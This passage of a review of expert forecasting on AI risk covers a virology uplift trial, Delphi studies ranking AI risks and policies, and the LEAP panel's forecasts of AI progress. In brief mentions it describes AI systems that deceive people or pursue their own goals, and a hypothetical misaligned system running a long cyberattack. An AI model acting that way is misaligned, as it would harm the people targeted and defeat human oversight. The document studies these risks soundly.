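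The trial doesn't show that AI was useless, though. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with plausible values from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success moderately less likely or much more likely.

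The trial is also a poor guide to the worst case. Its participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to analyze. A determined attacker might have more skill, more time and better models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that by November 2026 a model called Beam scored 52 percent on the text-only part of the virology test, tying for third place among 13 models. Human experts scored 21.1 percent. The trial gives a good reason not to translate such scores directly into risk, but it doesn't measure how much today's models would help.

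### What the forecasters did with the result

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the results of the trial and one another's forecasts. Asked about an outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage, 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and 9 raised them. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 percent. That change is too small to mean much, partly because the paper reports the original median for all 77 respondents as 0.3 percent in the main text and 0.2 percent in a footnote.

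The forecasts also moved closer together. In the first survey, the middle half of respondents ranged from 0.005 to 1 percent, a 200-fold difference. Parry and colleagues describe the ranges in the second survey as substantially narrower, although they don't say in the text by how much. This is more encouraging than the result of months of debate about extinction. But respondents saw the trial results and their colleagues' answers together, so nobody can tell whether they changed their forecasts because of the evidence or to match the group. The Institute could have separated these explanations by showing half of the respondents only the trial results.

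Skill at predicting the trial was only loosely related to views about outbreaks. The 15 respondents who forecast the trial best gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18 percent before seeing the results and 0.10 percent afterward. Their estimates were somewhat lower than those of the other respondents, but the difference is too small to settle how likely an outbreak is.

The Institute also asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in 2026 with newer models, in which 25 percent of the AI group and 5 percent of the internet group completed the core tasks. That result would raise their median estimate of outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. The increase is smaller than the fivefold difference in success rates because laboratory skill is only one requirement. Somebody must also want to cause an outbreak, obtain materials and avoid being caught, and some outbreaks would have nothing to do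 with AI.

Respondents didn't expect such a large effect soon. Their median forecast for the AI group's success rate was 7 percent for a repeat of the trial in 2026 and 11 percent for one in 2030. These forecasts are useful because a new trial could prove them wrong. The same kinds of forecaster had predicted that AI would pass the virology test years later than it did, so they may now be overreacting to one disappointing result.

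The median respondent in the second study would put the outbreak risk at 1.3 percent if half of the participants in a trial completed the core tasks. That is close to the 1.25 percent that experts in the first study gave if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Yet the same experts gave a slightly higher figure, 1.5 percent, if AI did well on a written test. This is odd, because a good test score shouldn't be more alarming than direct proof that beginners can do the work. The difference may just be noise between medians, but the experts may also have taken the test score as a sign of other changes.

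### When a condition is a sign of something else

If AI matches top virologists by early 2026, forecasters also learn that AI is progressing quickly in general, which might mean better tools for designing organisms or more powerful models in the hands of criminals. Their higher forecast of biological risk can reflect these possibilities as well as AI's skill in virology.

Suppose a forecaster thinks that the risk depends only on whether general AI progress is fast or slow, and that the virology test itself makes no difference.

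| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 10% | 90% |
| Chance that AI passes the test by early 2026 | 90% | 1% |
| Risk of an epidemic in 2028 | 1.6% | 0.16% |

The forecaster's overall risk is 0.1 × 1.6 + 0.9 × 0.16, or about 0.3 percent. If AI passes the test, the probability of fast progress rises to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.009), or about 91 percent, and the risk rises to about 1.5 percent. The median expert gave the same risk figures. But in this example, a law that stopped AI models from answering virology questions would not save any lives.

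People who study prediction markets have long known about this problem. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a hypothetical market on whether the United States would suffer a nuclear attack if a particular candidate became president. Kim Jong-Un staying in power in North Korea would make both her election and an attack more likely, so she looks dangerous even though electing her would not raise the risk. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* concludes that conditional markets can't be used to choose policies, because they show which events tend to occur together, not which ones cause others.

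The objection matters less for deciding when to act than for choosing a policy. A government can sensibly respond when AI passes the virology test, even if passing is only a sign of wider progress. To choose a policy, it needs to know what effect the safeguards themselves would have.

Respondents compared the risk with and without safeguards while assuming the same level of AI ability, so the safeguards couldn't simply be a sign of slower progress, but they could still be a sign of other things. Screening would look more effective than it is if the countries that require it also have better public health systems, and less effective if they passed the law after narrowly avoiding an outbreak. Organizers could reduce the problem by asking respondents to imagine that a lottery decided whether the law passed, with everything else unchanged. They could also ask how each safeguard is supposed to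 prevent an outbreak, because a rationale based only on the general competence of governments isn't evidence for screening.

Even if respondents judged the effects correctly, the 0.4 percent applies only if governments and companies adopt both safeguards in full. Keeping weights private may be harder than screening, because the model that tied with Beam on the virology test was made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that has usually published its models' weights. Screening doesn't depend on which model a person uses. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends a universal screening requirement that would cover orders from private companies and include checks on customers.

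### Probabilities too small to check

People have little practice distinguishing a probability of 0.3 percent from one of 1.5 percent. Ezra Karger, the economist who helped lead the 2022 tournament, says in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. Conditional questions may make this harder. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project on cancer of the esophagus in which medical experts struggled with the mathematical notation for conditional probabilities. Because the disease is rare, they also found it difficult or impossible to picture a hundred patients with particular characteristics. An epidemic that AI helped to cause may be even harder to picture, because nobody has seen one, whereas the medical experts had seen some patients.

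Policymakers need to know the level of risk as well as the relative change, although estimates of the relative change may be more reliable. Someone who can't tell 0.3 from 0.1 percent may still be right that a capability would make an epidemic five times as likely. But a fivefold increase from 0.005 percent adds 0.02 percentage points, or at least 20 expected deaths a year, while a fivefold increase from 1 percent adds 4 points, or at least 4,000 expected deaths a year. Both starting points are within the middle half of the answers in the first survey about the trial, and they could justify very different amounts of spending.

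Even ten years without such an epidemic would not settle how high the annual risk is. Someone who considers annual risks of 0.3 percent and 1.5 percent equally likely should be only 50.3 percent confident in the lower figure if 2028 passes without an epidemic, and about 53 percent confident after ten years without one.

More frequent forecasts would at least keep up with new AI models. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched its *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), in which several AI models estimate biological and other risks every week. They also estimate how these risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected. The Institute says the best models approach the accuracy of superforecasters on ordinary questions, but this doesn't show that they can judge events this rare.

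A more promising approach is to split the risk into steps, as in GovAI's model, and ask about each one. Forecasters could estimate how many people would attempt an attack, what share of them could make a virus with AI's help, and how often screening would stop their orders. Most of these probabilities are larger than that of an epidemic, and researchers can check some of them within a year or two through laboratory trials and test orders. The number of people who would attempt an attack is much harder to check, and any error in it directly affects the final estimate.

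## Delphi studies that rank AI risks and policies

Governments have to decide how much attention AI-assisted epidemics deserve compared with cyberattacks, fraud or unemployment. Two recent Delphi studies asked experts to help set such priorities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, looked for agreement among 272 experts, who rated 24 risks and judged who should deal with them. Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, asked 29 experts which AI policies would be good for Europe and which were likely to happen, mainly to bring out disagreement.

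Delphi studies that rank AI risks and policies are rare. According to Ojanen and colleagues, most earlier Delphi studies on AI covered its use in a single sector, such as healthcare, education or manufacturing. They cite a 2025 review of recent Delphi studies by Alon and colleagues as evidence that there is little work on governance.

### Who rated what

Saeri and colleagues emailed people in a database they had compiled, asked participants to nominate colleagues, approached professional networks and put a self-nomination form online. They invited 826 people through the database and nominations, and 163 of them (20 percent) completed the survey. They couldn't calculate a response rate for the professional networks or the online form. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Only nine participants said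 they worked at frontier AI companies.

Experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 163 people rated AI's lack of transparency but 34 rated environmental harm. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. They did this once for "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, and once assuming that governments and organizations make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce them. They also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 economic sectors were to each risk, and how responsible each kind of actor was for addressing it.

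The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, experts saw charts of the panel's ratings along with anonymous comments, and could change their own answers. By the end, 58 people had dropped out and 214 had completed all three rounds.

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10 percent for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it stayed above 10 percent for five risks and was at least 5 percent for all 24. The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity under business as usual.

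| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" means that AI systems can do things like deceive people or design weapons, whether the harm comes from misuse, an accident or the system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means that companies or countries release unsafe systems as they race one another.

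The order within this group means little, because the 95 percent confidence intervals for catastrophe overlap even between dangerous capabilities (16.9 to 26.4 percent) and false information (8.9 to 18.1 percent). Very different risks can also get the same severity score. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains in its online chart *Severity × Likelihood* that the score is an average of the five levels, weighted by their probabilities. A risk that is certain to cause severe harm (level 4) therefore scores 4, and so does one with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe (level 5) and a 25 percent chance of negligible harm (level 1). The catastrophe percentages are more useful than the score to someone who mainly wants to prevent the worst outcomes.

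Those percentages are means, so a few very high answers can raise them a lot. If eight experts gave a catastrophe a 5 percent chance and two gave it 85 percent, the mean would be 21 percent, even though most thought it unlikely. Saeri and colleagues say that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The scale covered ten kinds of harm. A catastrophe could be more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. It could also be harder to measure, such as a global collapse of democracy, a total surveillance state or a general inability to tell what is true. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

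The financial threshold caused the most trouble. Saeri and colleagues raised it from $10 billion to $100 billion after a pilot test, because some existing harms already exceeded the lower amount. But the "severe" category still ended at $10 billion, and one expert asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Several others treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. One of them wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year. Anyone who adds up annual losses should therefore consider a catastrophe almost certain, while someone who imagines a single disaster might put the probability at a few percent.

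Another expert pointed out that if 1 million software engineers who earn $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach the threshold even if society as a whole was better off. It was also unclear whether experts should count all harm involving AI or only harm that wouldn't have happened without it, and one expert asked about this during the study. Replying to Slattery's *Prioritizing Risks from AI* (2026), a summary by one of the study's organizers, the reader Vasco Grilo wondered whether the probabilities would be much different if they covered all causes, not just AI. If not, AI may be involved in harms that would have occurred anyway.

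For these reasons, the 21.5 percent figure can't be compared with forecasts of human extinction. In this study, a financial loss of $100 billion is enough to count as a catastrophe, while the threshold in the 2022 tournament was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues note that the tournament's forecasts for 2030 were between 0.01 and 0.35 percent. A person could consistently accept both these forecasts and the 21.5 percent figure.

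They also say their results agree with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", but that is a loose standard, since 2.2 percent is within an order of magnitude of 21.5 percent. The platform question they cite uses different thresholds again, 1,000 deaths or a $200 billion loss.

### Why the percentages can't be added

The experts did not estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, and adding up their estimates for individual risks would not give it. If 18 risks each had exactly a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total would be 180 percent. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85 percent (1 − 0.9¹⁸) if the risks were independent, but only 10 percent if the same events caused all 18. Saeri and colleagues warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

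Some of the categories also overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Other categories are causes of harm more than kinds of harm. One expert described governance failure as a direct cause of other harms, and another called interactions among AI agents a catalyst for other risks. If weak regulation lets a company release a dangerous model that enables a cyberattack, the attack could count under three categories.

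The broad categories make the ranking harder to use. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both governments' autonomous weapons programs and individuals who misuse ordinary AI tools. A ministry that sees this risk near the top still can't tell from the ranking whether to negotiate an arms treaty or improve the security of hospitals. Saeri and colleagues kept the categories broad so that experts wouldn't have too much to rate, which was reasonable for a first comparison.

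Experts struggled to rate "AI welfare and rights" because none of the ten kinds of harm on the scale covered harm to AI systems themselves. Saeri and colleagues left the category out of their main charts and warn that its low ratings don't mean the panel considered it unimportant.

### Who should act

Peter Slattery told MIT Sloan that a key aim was to work out "who needs to do what differently". For nearly all the risks, the panel's median expert considered developers of general-purpose AI "highly" or "primarily" responsible for addressing them. Governments, regulators and standards bodies received similar ratings for most risks. AI users and other people affected by AI were usually the most vulnerable, but experts gave them little or moderate responsibility. Saeri and colleagues observe that this is normal in safety regulation. For example, airline passengers suffer most from a crash, but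 manufacturers and regulators are responsible for preventing one.

For these ratings, consensus meant that at least 90 percent of experts were within one point of the median and more than 60 percent chose the median itself. (The supplement gives 50 percent instead of 60.) Severity had no consensus rule because each answer was a spread of probabilities.

Experts reached consensus most often at the top of the scale, 81 percent of the time when the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", compared with 14 percent when it was "moderately vulnerable". The consensus rule may explain some of this. A median of 5 on a five-point scale means that at least about half of the experts chose 5, which meets or nearly meets the second requirement, while a median of 3 doesn't guarantee this. But the first requirement is harder to meet at the top, where only ratings of 4 and 5 count as close, so the rule probably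 isn't the whole explanation.

### How far answers moved between rounds

Saeri and colleagues don't report how much the ratings changed from round to round, but comments in their supplement show that experts responded to the feedback in different ways. One expert had rated schools and universities "minimally vulnerable" to problems caused by interacting AI agents. After reading other people's comments, the expert changed this to "highly vulnerable", citing the spread of AI tutors and grading systems. Another kept their rating of all actors as highly vulnerable to false information, writing, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating".

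The comments don't show which response was more common, because Saeri and colleagues chose them to illustrate different lines of reasoning. Even a count of changed ratings would be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires already contained each person's earlier answers. This saved time, but it meant that someone who skipped a question looked the same as someone who reconsidered it and kept the same answer. The people who left might also have disagreed with the others more than those who stayed did, which would make the final panel look more united than the original one.

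The organizers could learn more by reporting each round's ratings from the 214 people who finished and by asking them to confirm any answer they left unchanged. Without these steps, the study shows what the panel believed at the end but not whether the discussion improved its judgment.

### Disagreements about facts and about values

Saeri and colleagues distinguish factual disagreements, which better evidence could in principle settle, from normative ones, which depend on people's values. They consider disagreement about vulnerability mostly factual, because it concerns who is exposed to which risks, and disagreement about responsibility mostly normative. For example, two experts could agree on exactly how a cloud company's computers contributed to an accident and still disagree about whether the company should be held responsible.

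The two kinds of disagreement need different remedies. More research could help a regulator find out which hospitals rely on fragile AI systems, but it couldn't settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a user. One expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife, arguing that the user eventually becomes more responsible than the manufacturer. Another compared AI to solar panels, arguing that their makers shouldn't have to look after unemployed coal miners. People settle questions like these through politics and law, and averaging the experts' answers would only hide that there is a choice to make.

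But the ratings only partly separate facts from values. The study defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence. Obligation is a question of values, but the other two are largely factual. For example, one expert said that cloud companies influence discrimination through the bias-detection tools they offer and the prices they charge, which is partly a claim about how the industry works. Separate ratings for the three parts would have shown how much of the disagreement was about values.

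Some disagreements were about the meaning of the question. One expert thought users weren't very vulnerable to security attacks on AI systems, because developers and deployers were the ones exposed, even though users would often suffer the harm. Another said that governance actors couldn't be vulnerable to governance failure because they were responsible for it. A clearer definition of vulnerability might resolve these disputes in a way that new evidence wouldn't.

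Sarma and colleagues add another useful category, disagreement about theoretical models. Experts disagreed in this way in their comments on whether AI might pursue its own goals. One expected AI by 2030 to complete engineering tasks that take people 40 to 80 hours, which would allow a misaligned system to carry out a long cyberattack. Another expected many narrow systems to cause smaller problems, and therefore gave less probability to the extremes. They had different models of what advanced AI would look like, and a chart of the panel's answers would do little to help either of them judge which model was better.

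Saeri and colleagues say that the Delphi method "exposes rather than resolves" such disagreements. They suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve them better, but the skeptics and worried experts who tried it in 2023 hardly changed their forecasts. It might work better for the factual disputes about vulnerability, where the two sides could agree on what evidence to collect.

### A Delphi that looked for disagreement

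Ojanen and colleagues used a Policy Delphi, a version of the method that aims to collect the strongest range of views on a policy question instead of seeking consensus. They invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second, but only 12 took part in both. The panel included academics, people from think tanks and other nonprofits, and officials from the European Commission and Parliament. Only two people from industry answered the first round, and one answered the second.

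The first round asked how probable and how desirable various developments were, on scales from 1 to 5.

| Development | Mean probability | Mean desirability |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances too fast for governments, leaving gaps in regulation | 4.2 | 1.7 |
| EU regulation hinders innovation and drives companies away | 2.6 | 1.9 |
| Robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade | 2.9 | 4.4 |
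| Citizen panels or similar bodies help govern AI in the EU | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| The European AI Office becomes a powerful enforcement agency | 3.2 | 3.9 |

Ojanen and colleagues call the difference between the two columns a "desirability-probability gap" and conclude that experts saw the most desirable policies as the least likely. The gap is real, but the conclusion is a little too strong, because 3 is neutral on this scale and the average expert thought global governance and citizen panels were about as likely as not. The panel also wasn't pessimistic about everything, since only about a fifth of members thought regulation was likely to drive companies away.

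The second round focused on policy. The panel rated resources for enforcement authorities as most important for keeping the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, useful as technology changes (4.4 out of 5). Regulatory sandboxes, where companies test products under a regulator's supervision, were rated least important, at 3.4. Eighty percent disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry to regulate itself. The panel strongly supported public computing infrastructure and tougher antitrust enforcement, but showed little enthusiasm for building up large European AI companies.

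Experts were more divided over whether to regulate computing power and chips directly, whether other countries would copy the EU's rules, and whether international cooperation should focus on the safety of the most advanced AI. Although their similar ratings of the overall risk from AI suggested agreement, their comments showed that some were thinking about harms to society in the next few years and others about threats to humanity's survival.

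This study was closer to two linked surveys than to a standard Delphi study. Ojanen and colleagues mentioned some general findings from the first round but didn't give the panel the detailed results or ask anyone to revise an answer, so the study can't show whether the experts would have changed their minds after reading opposing arguments.

The panel was also so small that one person's answer could change the reported level of consensus. Ojanen and colleagues reported "high" consensus when more than 80 percent of answers fell on two neighboring points of the scale. In the first round, 18 of 22 people (82 percent) thought it likely or very likely that AI would outpace governments. If one of them had answered "neutral", the consensus would have been "medium".

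The mix of panelists may matter even more. Officials and academics might favor better-funded regulators, and a panel with more people from industry might have rated self-regulation more favorably. Ojanen and colleagues note that formal regulation and citizens' juries were among the least popular measures in a 2023 Delphi study on AI ethics. The two studies differed in both their participants and their questions, so neither result represents expert opinion in general.

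Saeri's much larger panel has its own selection problem. People who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and most worried about the risks they have chosen to study. One question, which let everyone choose their top three concerns from the full list, gives some sign of this. Overreliance on AI came eighth on that question but only 20th in the specialists' severity ratings, so specialists and the whole panel may rank risks differently, though this doesn't show which group is more accurate. Asking some experts to rate risks outside their field would show how much specialization affects the ratings.

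### Neither panel compared specific safeguards

The experts weren't judging any particular safeguard, so the fall from 21.5 to 12 percent for dangerous capabilities doesn't show that any specific one works. Saeri and colleagues described "pragmatic" measures in one sentence, so one expert may have imagined stricter testing of AI models and another an international treaty. The risks with the highest starting probabilities fell furthest, perhaps because experts thought they were easier to reduce, or because they had more room to fall. The study's results are consistent with either explanation.

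A government therefore can't use the results to choose between, for example, testing models before release and protecting companies' model weights from theft. Starting with the highest-ranked risk might even be a mistake if a cheap measure could nearly eliminate a smaller one. Ojanen's panel did consider specific policies, but it rated how important or desirable they were, not how much harm they would prevent.

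Saeri and colleagues suggest another Delphi study to assess how effective mitigations are. The study would be more useful if it named each mitigation and asked for the probability of a particular harm with and without that mitigation, as the biological-risk survey did. With 24 risks and dozens of possible mitigations, no expert could answer every question, so the organizers would have to choose a few important pairs of risks and mitigations.

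## Repeated panels and yearly surveys on near-term AI progress

The Delphi panels mostly gave ratings that will be hard to check later. Two other projects ask mainly about things anyone can look up, such as test scores and revenue. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people every month, and the website AI Digest runs a yearly survey. LEAP's members answer alone, so the panel helps show what near-term questions can achieve without discussion.

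### Who is on the panel

The Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 and plans to run it for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the first three waves. The participants were 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The experts were 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists.

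The institute wanted experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult. It compiled lists from sources such as highly cited papers, the teams behind leading AI models, economics conferences and think tanks. Of the roughly 4,000 people listed, 280 (7 percent) completed at least one survey. Invited experts could also recommend colleagues.

With so few taking part, the panel could easily be unrepresentative. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long been interested in AI risk, were 14 percent of the original list but 28 percent of respondents. Staff of top AI labs were 18 percent of the list but 8 percent of respondents. Murphy and colleagues gave underrepresented groups more weight, which barely changed the results. This is reassuring, but weighting can't correct for everything. For example, if skeptical economists ignore the invitation, giving more weight to the economists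 who accepted won't represent the skeptics' views.

Each wave has five or six questions. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the institute awards prizes for accurate forecasts and good rationales. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey, and the median superforecaster spent 90.

Before panelists answer, the institute tells them how it will decide each outcome, and the details can matter. In Wave 9, which ended on June 10, 2026, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the suspension didn't count because Anthropic had already released the models. A strict rule makes scoring fair,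 but panelists who foresaw forceful government action get no credit for this case.

### Agreement without discussion

Murphy and colleagues compared experts and superforecasters on 68 forecasts in which a higher or lower answer clearly meant faster progress. The two groups' answers were statistically indistinguishable on 69 percent of them. Where they differed, superforecasters usually expected less progress. For example, the median expert thought self-driving cars would provide 20 percent of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 8 percent.

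The four kinds of expert also gave similar answers. Of 408 comparisons between them, 32 (7.8 percent) were statistically significant, and chance alone would produce about 5 percent. Economists weren't consistently more skeptical than industry employees, but the groups were small, so moderate differences could go unnoticed.

In the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters argued for months and still disagreed widely about extinction risk. LEAP's panelists hardly communicate, yet its experts and superforecasters mostly agree. This suggests that agreement depends more on the kind of question than on discussion, especially since the tournament's groups also often disagreed less on near-term questions. The comparison is imperfect because LEAP has a different mix of experts and began after ChatGPT had changed many people's expectations.

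Forecasters' opinions can also change without debate. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question from the previous summer about how important AI will be by 2040. Panelists used a "technological Richter scale", on which a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, scores 7 and a technology of the century, such as electricity, scores 8. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares the answers of people who took part both times. The experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which roughly halved the gap between them.

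The change is most likely due to nine months of AI progress. Newcomers to the panel can't explain it, because the institute compared the same people. But panelists could read the published results of earlier waves, and some may have moved their answers toward the group's after doing so.

### How much of the spread is disagreement

For many questions, panelists give their 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. Murphy and colleagues fit a curve to each panelist's answers, average the curves, and use the law of total variance to break down the variance. Across these questions, 49 percent of it came from uncertainty within each panelist's forecast and 51 percent from differences between panelists.

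One question was about the share of US work hours in which people will use generative AI in 2030. The median expert said 18 percent, but the middle half of the experts' averaged probability distribution runs from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. Experts also disagreed more about later dates. Their disagreement alone would give a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points for 2025 and about 15 points for 2030.

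These figures depend partly on the shape of the fitted curves, and they don't show how much of the disagreement comes from different underlying models. The panelists' rationales, which total 1.7 million words over the first three waves, help show this.

One expert thought that progress since ChatGPT's release gave no reason to expect rapid progress in the next five years. Another called the last three years of progress immense and expected highly autonomous systems. Both had seen the same events, so another year of similar news might not bring their views closer together.

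Other rationales are easier to test. Experts who expected many self-driving taxis argued that more cars would collect more data, which would make the cars safer and allow further expansion. Those who expected few argued that engineers have to adapt the technology to each region, so success in Phoenix wouldn't carry over to New York. If companies needed less and less time to start operating in each new city, that would support the first group's argument.

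### Forecasts of coding, mathematics and task length

The institute plans to score panelists as more questions resolve. One panelist has already compared some of the panel's forecasts with what happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*).

| Question | When asked | Median expert's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | At least 33% soon after the survey |
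| Score on FrontierMath (research-style mathematics problems) | Mid-2025 | 75% by end of 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Longest software tasks completed with 80% success | Spring 2026 | 3.4 hours by end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 8, 2026 |
| AI solves or substantially assists with a Millennium Prize problem | Aug.–Sept. 2025 | 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September 2026 |

The panel's coding forecast was about five years too slow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached the score expected for 2030 soon after the survey closed in December 2025. As a reader pointed out, the test had only 15 problems, so the score is less precise than it looks. GPT-5.2 solved five of them. The four previous leading models had solved one each, and three different problems between them. The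 experts' forecast of 14 percent therefore meant about two problems. Todd gives a higher score for the end of 2025, 53 percent, which would make the forecast look even worse.

For the task-length question, METR estimates how long software tasks take human experts, then finds the longest ones that an AI model can complete 80 percent of the time. METR's better-known figures use a 50 percent success rate and are much longer. The record at 80 percent was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20, 2026. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That increase was already more than four-fifths of the gain that the median expert expected by the end of the year.

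The experts also gave a 50 percent chance that AI would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030. Reaching eight hours from the Mythos result would take less than one and a half further doublings. The superforecasters expected faster progress than the experts on this question, with a median forecast of 2028.

Poor starting data may explain some of the errors. Todd reports that most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4 percent of work by the end of 2025, but that the actual figure was 5.7 percent. The institute had shown panelists a baseline of 2 percent from an early draft of a paper. A later version gave a range of 1.6 to 6.6 percent.

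Todd says that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, experts did somewhat better, and AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The leaders' small error is striking because they had expected much faster progress than LEAP's median expert. But Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so his article is weaker evidence than a score covering every resolved question would be.

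### The Navier–Stokes result

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to each of seven Millennium Prize problems. When LEAP asked about them, mathematicians had solved only one. In September 2026, AI at OpenAI solved another by showing that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can sometimes "blow up" (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026). OpenAI had put thousands of AI agents to work on the question, according to Conover's *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026). Mathematicians have argued over OpenAI's conduct, but AI contributed substantially, whoever deserves credit for the earlier ideas.

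The 60 percent forecast for 2040 could still have been a good one, since an event with a 60 percent chance should usually happen. The forecast for 2027 is a harder test. The median expert gave 10 percent, a quarter of experts gave 3 percent or less, and the most optimistic tenth gave at least 44.5 percent. The result was about 15 times as likely under a forecast of 44.5 percent as under one of 3 percent.

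LEAP's experts still came closer than the AI researchers in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey, whose median date for solving such a problem was about 2054. This may be partly because LEAP also counted substantial assistance. Its experts also answered eight months later, after AI had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

The rationales show that a good forecast can rest on a partly wrong reason. Optimists often cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems, later identified as Navier–Stokes, and might do so within 18 months. The optimists were right about the problem and nearly right about the date, but a different company solved it.

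Some pessimists gave low forecasts because they thought current AI could only recombine known techniques and would need an entirely new design to make deep discoveries. The Navier–Stokes result is strong evidence against that view. Others pointed out that the Clay institute waits at least two years after publication before awarding a prize, which made 2027 almost impossible however good AI became. They may have doubted the speed of the prize committee more than the ability of AI. Readers need the rationales to tell these two kinds of low forecast apart.

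### Questions settled by other people's opinions

For some questions that no official statistic can answer, such as whether AI progress has been "rapid", the institute uses the panel's own later opinion as the answer. In the first wave, it described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI in 2030, then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer.

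The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 percent, which the first version of the white paper reported as a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that a share of votes isn't a probability. A candidate expected to win 55 percent of the vote might have an 80 or 90 percent chance of winning.

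The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed how far apart the two numbers can be. Suppose an expert sees a 23 percent chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert thinks 85 percent of panelists will recognize it, and if it doesn't, 20 percent will choose "rapid" anyway. The expected share is:

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

This is the best answer if the institute scores forecasts by squared error, as titotal says it does. If it used absolute error, the best answer would be 20 percent, the more likely of the two results. Neither number is the expert's probability of rapid progress.

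By early December 2025 the institute had corrected the wording of the white paper, which now says the average expert thinks that 23 percent of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The new wording describes the question accurately but can't show how panelists understood it. One superforecaster admitted misreading the question, and others probably did too, since the institute itself had described it inconsistently.

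The institute had good reasons for asking about the panel, since it can eventually score such forecasts and so reward accuracy. Ezra Karger, one of the authors, added that someone who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what other experts will say. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the report's main findings, which titotal called a fair point. But titotal suggested asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that the institute can score. This would take only a little more time and would separate beliefs about AI from beliefs about the panel.

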